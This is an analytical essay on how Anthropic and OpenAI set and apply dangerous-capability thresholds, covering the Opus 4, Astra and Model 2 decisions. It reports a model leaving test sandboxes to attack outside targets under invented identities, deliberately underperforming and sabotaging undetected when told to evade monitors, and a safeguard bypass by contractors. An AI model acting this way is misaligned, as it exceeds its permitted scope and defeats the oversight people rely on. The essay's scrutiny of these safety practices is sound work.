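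The rule is to designate a model when the odds that it is dangerous are higher than *C* to *H*, which in the first example is 1 to 50. From this, a developer can work out how much evidence it needs to avoid a designation. Suppose its experts initially think there is a one in five chance that a new model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. To lower those odds to 1 to 50, they need a test result that is 12.5 times as likely to come from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. A model's failure on a rule-out test might be evidence that strong, but a trial with ten people in each group will rarely provide it, because either kind of model could easily score close to the line.

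The ratio of fifty is only an illustration, and *H* is especially hard to estimate. *H* is an expected loss, since most dangerous models would never lead to an attack. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a calculation by Anthropic that a 1% annual probability of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars. By the same arithmetic, an unprotected model that raised the annual probability of such an event by one in ten thousand would cause expected damages of billions of dollars a year.

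Anthropic has offered some evidence that people try to use its models for research that could lead to biological weapons. In September 2026 it announced that it had blocked several such attempts (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*). In one case, someone wanted help with a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. This case is weak evidence about the size of *H*, since a person who applies for a research grant may well be a scientist with ordinary motives. But it shows how hard it is to tell such scientists from people who intend harm.

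The same difficulty raises *C*. OpenAI set its monitors for ChatGPT agent to catch as much as possible and accepted more false alarms as a result. On a set of difficult examples, the monitor that made the final judgement caught 84% of the dangerous material, but about 35% of what it flagged was not dangerous. The rate for ordinary users will differ, because OpenAI chose those examples for their difficulty. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocked questions about how toxins sharply lower blood pressure would hinder the development of similar drugs. Anthropic also warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

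The rule also assumes that the safeguards work. If they prevent only a fraction *e* of the harm, a developer should designate when *p* exceeds *C* ÷ (*C* + *e* × *H*). With *H* still fifty times *C*, the minimum *p* rises from 2% to about 4% if safeguards stop half the harm, and to 17% if they stop a tenth of it. Weak safeguards should therefore be improved, but by this arithmetic they also make a precautionary designation less worthwhile.

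A developer bears most of *C*, in staff, computing and frustrated customers, while most of *H* would fall on people who have never used its products. A company that weighed only its own losses would therefore designate much later than the rule implies when *H* includes everyone's losses. Anthropic and OpenAI did designate early, to their credit, but the rule does not guarantee that the next company will.

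### Commitments that changed before the release

The most pointed criticism of the Opus 4 release was that Anthropic had not kept an earlier commitment. In its first policy, in September 2023, the company had committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete pointed out that the version of 14 May 2025, in force when Opus 4 came out, did not do so. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted that, but noted that the original commitment had also covered detailed "warning sign evaluations", which were still missing.

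Anthropic could rule out the need for ASL-4 before it had listed the level's safeguards. It only had to show that Opus 4 was below the capability that would trigger ASL-4, which it had described in general terms. But without that list, the company could not know whether it would be able to meet the next level in time, and the 2023 promise was meant to prepare it to do so. Later events partly support the critics. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its higher levels were still largely undefined. It had considered defining them in a way that made compliance easy, but decided that this would defeat their purpose and restructured the policy instead.

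On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic also amended the policy footnote that sets out which insiders the ASL-3 security standard must stop. The amended footnote covers "basic" insiders, meaning people with no access to the systems that process model weights. It excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights, who have standing access to those systems or can request temporary access.

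Anthropic can partly defend narrowing the standard. Employees outside the standard still need a second person's approval to access the weights, and the limits on outgoing data still apply to them. The company also committed to strengthening its protections against insiders as it prepared for higher levels. No security standard covers everybody, and one with explicit limits is more useful than one that overstates its coverage. The timing is harder to defend. When a company narrows a standard a week before the first model that has to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether the company clarified the standard or lowered it to a level it could meet.

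The dispute is partly about how public a change has to be. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the policy could not just be changed at any time. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. Obsolete complained that the dropped ASL-4 promise did not appear in the main list of changes on the company's website, only in a marked-up document linked from it.

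Mowshowitz took up the same problem in August 2026, after Anthropic had reworded its threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax their rules, because otherwise nobody would write strict ones, but argues that they should need a much stronger reason to change a rule in response to a model that is about to test it. Companies should also, in Mowshowitz's view, honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count. Still, Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and its rivals to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold, whatever the wording. Anthropic's handling of Opus 4 fits that expectation, since the company loosened the policy text that applied to the model and still gave it more protection than any earlier model.

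### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it would keep evaluating the model. By February 2026 its models were in the "zone of ambiguity" described earlier, and Anthropic still could not say whether they had definitively passed the threshold.

The safeguards protect the public equally well whether the developer calls a model dangerous or possibly dangerous. A company that has already paid for them has little reason to spend months on a trial whose main result might be permission to remove them. A designation that never becomes a finding is arguably a perfectly good outcome.

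Anthropic had hoped to use a crossed threshold to press other developers and governments to act. It said in 2026 that this part of the plan had mostly failed, because its internal uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

Under the decision rule, if *H* is fifty times *C*, a developer should designate a model even when it thinks the model is 95% likely to be harmless. A legislator who sees the announcement learns only that the company's estimate of the danger is above a low bar, which could mean 3% or 90%. The legislator's own *C* is also larger, since a law would burden every developer. The evidence that justifies one company's caution may therefore be much weaker than what a government would want before it acts. Developers could tell outsiders more by publishing their probability estimates.

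Anthropic named ambiguity as an obstacle, and it also blamed a political climate that had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. It is hard to know how much a firm finding would have changed, because a government that wanted faster AI development might have found reasons to discount that too.

Precaution also becomes harder to sustain as safeguards become more expensive. Anthropic said it could meet ASL-3 at reasonable cost to the company but warned that this might not be true at higher levels. If safeguards cost ten times as much and the harm stayed the same, the probability needed to justify them would rise from about 2% to 17%. The harm would probably grow too, which would lower the required probability. The burden can include interrupted work, as when OpenAI paused internal work over Astra in August 2026.

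### From Opus 4 to CB-1

Anthropic did not use its right to withdraw the safeguards. It reported in February 2026 that it had been improving them since activating them, and it has continued to apply similar protections to later models under a threshold it now calls CB-1.

The wording of the threshold has changed. For Opus 4, the threshold was the ability to significantly assist people with basic scientific training in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, defines a CB-1 model as one that can significantly help such people "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The newer version drops radiological and nuclear weapons, adds the requirement of catastrophic potential,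 and requires help with deployment as well as with creating or obtaining the weapon. Each change makes the threshold somewhat harder to reach, so a model that counts as CB-1 would probably have met the older definition.

According to the same notes, Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" CB-1, gave specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time, and was good at combining knowledge from different fields. "Likely crossed" is firmer than anything Anthropic wrote about Opus 4, but the threshold concerns people with basic training, so time saved by experts is indirect evidence. The protections listed are recognisably those of May 2025: more robust classifiers, controlled exemptions, payments for finding jailbreaks and security for the model weights. With these in place, Anthropic considered the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible".

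### Eleven months without the filters

That kind of assessment depends on the filters being switched on. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a new Risk Report that it had not run its new classifiers on any of its outside contractors' traffic from May 2025, when it first deployed models with them, until April 2026. These contractors converse with the models and judge the answers, and Anthropic uses their judgements in training. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

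The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and also the logging that would have drawn attention to suspicious conversations, so finding them required going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of them had no screening that could have stopped even a "CB-1 threat actor", the kind of modestly skilled attacker the safeguards are supposed to stop. Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

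ASL-3 allowed Anthropic to give trusted users a less protected model if other controls gave equivalent assurance, and the policy suggested vetting, secure access, monitoring and logging. Here the vetting was weak and there was no monitoring. The gap also shows how a precautionary designation can lose value without anyone noticing. In the decision rule, *e* was close to zero for these 50,000 people, but the company assessed risk as if the filters applied to them.

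Anthropic then searched the transcripts by having one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had sent and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both peaceful and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

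Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short, and it thinks a model helps a weapon-maker mainly through long collaboration. This is only partly reassuring. The exchanges average about 2,700 per person, so a contractor could have had a lot of contact with the model through short conversations. Mowshowitz doubts that long collaboration is the main risk, arguing that an attacker stuck on one step may need only one good answer. A search for harmful content is also most likely to miss a careful user who breaks a project into innocent-looking questions. Still, the contractors had other work to do, and there is no sign that any of them was trying to build a weapon.

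Anthropic concluded from the discovery that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It had reason to think so, because in April 2026 an outside tip led it to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

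Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 rated the risk from its models as very low, while the contractor traffic was still unfiltered and the company had not considered its feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has also since raised its rating for that period to low. It says it published the details partly so that other developers would check their own systems for the same fault.

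## GPT-6 Astra and the finding that a threshold had been reached

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September it found that Astra met the threshold, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. By contrast, nine months after releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic still could not say whether its models had definitively passed its threshold for biological weapons. Hacking ability is easier to settle because testers can let the model attempt the attack itself.

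### The two conditions for Critical

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The zero-day condition is that the model, equipped with tools, can find flaws and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many important and hardened systems in actual use, "without human intervention". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, and so has not patched, to do something the software should not allow. The whole-attack condition is that the model can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack against hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

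The High level already covers a model that automates attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical therefore differs from High in how well defended the targets are, how many of them the model can break, and how new its methods are. OpenAI worries that someone acting alone could use a Critical model to cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. The judgement about Astra depends on the words "many" and "hardened", but the definition of Critical gives no number for the first and no test for the second.

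### What OpenAI did after 7 August

OpenAI reached its first conclusion on the evening of 6 August, after several days of internal tests and some expert assessments, and published it the next day. It called the tests preliminary. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

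OpenAI was already tightening security because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an incident that did not involve Astra. After the break-in, the company put a two-week pause on some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing a task well. The pause covered part of Astra's training, but it was a response to the break-in and not to the finding about Astra.

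Besides pausing work that did not meet its new security requirements, OpenAI responded to the finding by confining Astra to isolated test environments, restricting its access to networks and tools, and encrypting its weights. Staff could use new Astra models as coding agents only after the models had passed tests of whether they behaved as intended and then gone through a period of limited use.

OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing and examine the model's actions and written reasoning. The system alerts staff to the most serious cases, and they are expected to stop the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity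 it monitored.

OpenAI held back its largest planned training run, intended for future versions of Astra, until 28 August. It was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, when it announced that Astra was Critical.

### The evidence for the finding

One of OpenAI's automated tests was ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code on web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed the problem, and has to build a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. The benchmark pools five attempts at each flaw, so Astra managed to run its own code in at least one of the five attempts at every flaw.

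This result is weak evidence for a Critical rating. The flaws were public and the patch showed the model where to look, so the test could not show that Astra can find unknown flaws. OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning Astra had seen the flaws, or published attacks on them, during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it was given, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and exploited that instead.

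OpenAI's staff therefore built a new test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in its attacks. OpenAI had designed the test to measure attacks on known flaws, but these two discoveries are directly relevant to the zero-day condition.

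In another new test, Sandbox Bench, the model had to break 22 pieces of software similar to those OpenAI uses in its own systems. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra broke 10 of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. OpenAI does not rely on this software alone to contain its models, so the result does not mean Astra could break out of the company's systems.

The expert-led assessments match the wording of the threshold most closely. OpenAI's security experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and on the kernel, or core, of an operating system. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents working on parts of the job in parallel. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

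After 29 hours, Astra had combined several previously unknown flaws in the browser into an attack that ran commands outside the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account on the operating system to full control of the machine.

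The published evidence for the whole-attack condition is thinner. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, ran Astra through ten long scenarios in which the model has to plan an operation, adapt and recover from setbacks. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in 59% of attempts, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Meeting either condition is enough to reach the threshold, and the finding seems to rest mainly on the zero-day condition, which OpenAI paraphrased when it explained the rating.

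### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI needed a demonstration to say that Astra met the Critical threshold, whereas results too strong to dismiss were enough to say that it could not rule Critical out. It attributes the change to more evidence and additional evaluations, but it has not dated the tests, so outsiders cannot tell which results it already had on 7 August. The attacks on the browser and the operating system probably mattered most, since they come closest to what the threshold describes.

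The usual weaknesses of capability tests also affect this evidence less. Poor elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is, but it cannot explain a working attack on current software. Astra also could not have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported. OpenAI had no comparable evidence in biology, where it treated Astra as High as a precaution.

The evidence is less convincing for the "many" part of the threshold. OpenAI describes two successful expert-led attacks and says that the targets *included* a browser and an operating-system kernel, which leaves open whether Astra tried others and failed. It does not say how often Astra would succeed on a repeat attempt, or how GPT-5.6 Sol would have done on the same targets. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the product names and methods, since some systems may still lack patches, but outsiders cannot yet check the strongest evidence.

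The main outside evidence on whether Astra can attack "hardened" targets weighs against the finding. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none of the seven in the most difficult group. Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

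Irregular's findings do not refute OpenAI's. Irregular switched off the content sandbox in its browser challenge, so Astra never had to escape it, while OpenAI reports an attack that did escape the sandbox. The two may also have used different targets and different amounts of computing power. Irregular did find that Astra could compromise important software, including a widely used open-source database, by letting an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Still, the only published successes against software described as hardened are OpenAI's.

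OpenAI's summary also replaces "without human intervention" with the looser "without a person guiding each step". In the browser test, people chose the target, noticed that the first copy was too weak and asked for a second attempt. None of this involved telling Astra how to break in, so the looser wording seems fair, but a strict reader could object to it.

Breaking a browser also does not by itself cause severe harm. OpenAI's worst scenarios for misuse are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. An attacker could use a browser exploit as one step in any of these, but none of the attacks OpenAI describes in detail achieved any of these outcomes.

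The Critical rating is nonetheless reasonable. Astra found previously unknown flaws in important software and turned them into working attacks largely on its own, which is the ability the threshold is meant to identify. Waiting for proof across dozens of systems would have meant continuing to develop the model under weaker protections. If OpenAI was wrong, it mostly lost time and computing power, though a Critical rating is also good publicity for a model's power.

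### What the framework required during development

The April 2025 version of the framework was in force, and OpenAI had confirmed in May 2026 that it remained the basis for managing the most serious risks. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI did not halt all development. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing met the new security requirements and continued, while a significant number of other workloads stayed on hold. Whether this broke the rule depends partly on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold. If it doesn't, the duty to halt began only on 1 September, and by then OpenAI said it had adequate safeguards, so the rule never stopped any work.

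If a precautionary designation does count, OpenAI should have halted all development on 7 August until it had specified its Critical standard. The company could reply that it wrote the new security requirements first and allowed only work that met them. This defence is plausible because the rule requires the company to specify safeguards before resuming, and OpenAI had begun to do so. But the halt is meant to make the company work out what protection a Critical model needs before building it further, and OpenAI was doing both at once.

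It is also unclear when OpenAI specified the standard. According to the 1 September announcement, safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws or attacking hardened targets. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI published no pass mark for these goals. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, had already criticised the standards for High models because it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". That criticism was right, and the weakness matters more at Critical, where the same kind of judgement decides whether development can continue.

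OpenAI still slowed down, though this put it at a real disadvantage. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report.

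### Release with restricted access

OpenAI released Astra widely but limited what most people could do with it. The ordinary version reviews code and fixes flaws but refuses more advanced requests, such as building an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. A small group of testers got access to the advanced abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

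The ordinary version completed 2.4% of tasks that involve building a proof-of-concept exploit, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. OpenAI's published scores on the V8 tests reflect Daybreak Blue access, so protection against misuse of that level of ability depends heavily on vetting and monitoring the people who get access. Daybreak Blue still has some limits, and on a separate test of advanced cyber requests, many of them outside the programme's defensive purpose, Astra fully completed only 3.5%.

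OpenAI ran automated attacks to find ways around the restrictions, and one measured portion of them used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. The attacks found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private red-teaming organisations then found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra by itself refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not be enough, because an attacker can try many times.

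OpenAI also monitors Astra's use of tools outside the company and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. The monitor runs alongside the model, so a harmful action may finish before the monitor stops it. For some requests through OpenAI's API, the system can send an alert but cannot pause the conversation.

### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The AISI results that OpenAI published with the release mostly concern how Astra behaves and how easily people can monitor it. They help in judging whether the safeguards are good enough, but they don't test whether the Critical rating was right.

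AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise and attacked other targets. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project, invented identities, and made useful contributions to win the maintainers' trust. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. It often asked for permission before acting, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

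No real system was at risk, and Astra frequently considered that the environment might be simulated. AISI did not yet know whether Astra attacked only because it had correctly worked this out. If so, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. In a post of 28 September, AISI reported that Astra made such unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

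This fits poorly with OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned, meaning more likely to act as its developers intend, than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planted tempting but forbidden targets in a set of very hard hacking problems. Sol made a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI had not trained Astra on this test, so the improvement is some evidence that it behaves better in general. But the test involved only two planted targets, while AISI's scenarios let the model look for its own, and a model can learn to respect one kind of boundary and still cross another.

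AISI also found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that Astra, without writing out any reasoning, could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for Sol. Both abilities could help a model evade monitors that read its reasoning. AISI did not have time to test whether Astra would do so while carrying out tasks.

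### The dispute over releasing a Critical model

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, lists the problem of monitoring among the most important facts about the launch. When staff instructed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out simulated sabotage undetected. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* made the criticism that understanding what a model is doing becomes harder just as it becomes more important. *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) went further, calling the model's progress in alignment "hard not to also read as progress in discretion".

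OpenAI responds that the model's alignment is the first layer of protection and monitoring is the second. It points out that Astra evaded monitoring largely when staff told it to. Monitors that checked Astra's actions as well as its reasoning did much better, and the most sensitive of them missed almost nothing in one set of sabotage tests. The company also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It argues that defenders need Astra's abilities to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

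The argument that the model helps defenders is strong, but it mainly supports Daybreak Blue, which gives advanced abilities to users OpenAI has vetted. It does much less to justify releasing a version that won't build exploits to everyone else, which depends on the model's general usefulness and on the restrictions holding. The tests of the restrictions against misuse are fairly reassuring. The evidence about the model acting on its own is more mixed, because OpenAI relies mainly on alignment to prevent this, and AISI's simulations cast doubt on the model's alignment.

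### Ratings of later models

On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna. It treated both as High in cybersecurity, rather than Critical like Astra, with the same safeguards it had used for their GPT-5.6 predecessors. The GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol, released on 17 November, are both Critical, so the Sol line went from High to Critical in eight weeks.

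## Findings that a threshold has not been reached

OpenAI could show that Astra had reached the Critical threshold because Astra broke into real software. To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer has to name something the model cannot do, then argue that any model past the threshold could do it. Developers used to rely on rule-out tests for this. Once models pass those tests, the developer must find a harder task that the model still fails or rely on the judgement of people who have used it.

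In 2026, Anthropic repeatedly found its models below its thresholds for automating AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2), but with less and less confidence.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

Anthropic fears that AI systems able to do most of the work of improving AI could speed up progress faster than anyone could manage. Until late February 2026, its policy included a threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but conceded that ruling it out took judgements "more subjective than we would like".

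Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. If it had, Anthropic would have had to set out the main dangers of a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic did this anyway in its *Sabotage Risk Report*, so that its compliance would not depend on a difficult judgement about capability.

Later that month, Anthropic published its evidence in its first Risk Report, and most of the tests no longer supported its case. In one internal suite, where a model improves machine-learning code and trains smaller models, Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks. Another suite used scaled-down versions of research projects that Anthropic staff had worked on. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence with an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. However, the model solved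 only about 21 of the 45 hardest problems in a public software-engineering benchmark on average. Anthropic also estimated, with low confidence, that AI progress had been fairly steady over the previous year.

Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 had not reached a dangerous-capability threshold rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the tools and software around it. Staff said the model could not manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

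Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to replace one junior researcher was far from being able to automate all of Anthropic's research. It also treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, because it understands AI research best. It therefore rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low.

Nine months earlier, Anthropic had put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in response to an uplift result just below its line. This time the model scored above the line, and the company turned to its staff's opinions. This is defensible, since a score above a rule-out line shows only that the test can no longer rule out the capability. But it meant that Anthropic replaced a number it had set in advance with answers it had to interpret.

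### METR's objections

METR reviewed this part of the Risk Report in March and April 2026, with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone.

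METR's most damaging criticism is that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who saw a 45% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher would have ticked the same box as one who thought it impossible. All 16 employees could have put the chance at 45%, and Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. Yet the decision rule described earlier can require safeguards at a probability of about 2%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

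Five of the 16 staff did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either forecast a different or easier threshold or, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model. Nobody followed up with the staff whose first answers implied low risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. It found that one of them had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that 15 people were below 50% after follow-up and one was unknown. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

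The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and staff read at the start that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the stricter safety level in or out. The table with the crucial question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these problems and the small sample minor.

METR also doubted that Anthropic's staff could judge Opus 4.6 accurately, citing its own 2025 trial in which experienced software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. If Anthropic's staff erred in the same direction, they would have overrated the model, and the negative finding would be better supported than the survey suggests. But METR was especially worried about people's guesses at what a model could do with better tools, and the trial did not measure those.

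METR also pointed out that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the direction, progress could speed up enormously without the model replacing the whole staff. METR thought it likely that AI research would become automatable before weapons research or hacking, but Anthropic had not shown this, and METR wanted an explicit argument for it.

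METR agreed with the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the Risk Report. It had its own measurements of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. The lack of reports is good evidence, since many people would have had reason to publicise such a result. However, a developer doesn't have months of public use as evidence when it decides whether to release a model.

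### Nine-fold and 81-fold progress

Anthropic's rewritten policy of 24 February has no threshold for entry-level work. The remaining one covers models that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic considers this threshold met in either of two situations:

- Its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
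- AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

To count as double, the new pace must be twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect. It must also be twice the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

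Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Progress multiplies from year to year, so the yearly factor has to be squared. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient:

3 × 3 = 9

Together these amount to a nine-fold "effective scale-up". Two such years in a row give

9 × 9 = 81

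so a developer progressing at double the rate would achieve an 81-fold scale-up in one year, not an 18-fold one. If computing power kept growing only three-fold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in the year, because 3 × 27 = 81. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one. AI that speeded up only the work on algorithms would therefore have to triple the pace of that work to meet the threshold.

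Anthropic has revised this definition twice since the February rewrite. The February text described compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", and some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. On 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress itself. Anthropic said on its website that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to reflect its intent.

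According to hugobowne's notes in *Autonomy Threat Models* on the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, even a four-fold gain in productivity does not double the rate of progress, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns. By that reasoning, the 100% median gain that staff reported for Opus 4.6 fell well short of the threshold.

The July revision dealt with a different case, in which progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools restored it. AI would then be doubling the rate of progress, though the trend would look steady from outside. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because a steady trend gives reason to expect the same pace to continue, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway process in which AI improves AI. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

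Anthropic's reasoning holds only while the forces slowing progress last. If they were temporary, such as a chip shortage, the AI-driven gain would cause progress to accelerate suddenly when they ended, and Anthropic would learn that its models had crossed the threshold only after the pace had changed. The definition lets the company act on acceleration it expects, which would help if it forecast the change in time. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable.

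### The August 2026 finding

As its models improved, Anthropic became less confident that they were below the threshold. In April it found that Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model, according to hugobowne's notes. Its next Risk Report, on 14 August, also covered an unreleased model, Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) described as more capable than Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's strongest released model. Anthropic again found that the threshold had not been reached. Its confidence had fallen because its "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer detected improvements, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

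To replace those evaluations, Anthropic built a test called CoBench, in which a model has to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks a model able to fully substitute for its researchers would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Model 2 is fairly clearly below 85%, with a gap of 22 points. But it scored eight points higher than the best earlier model, and three more gains of that size would take a model past 85%.

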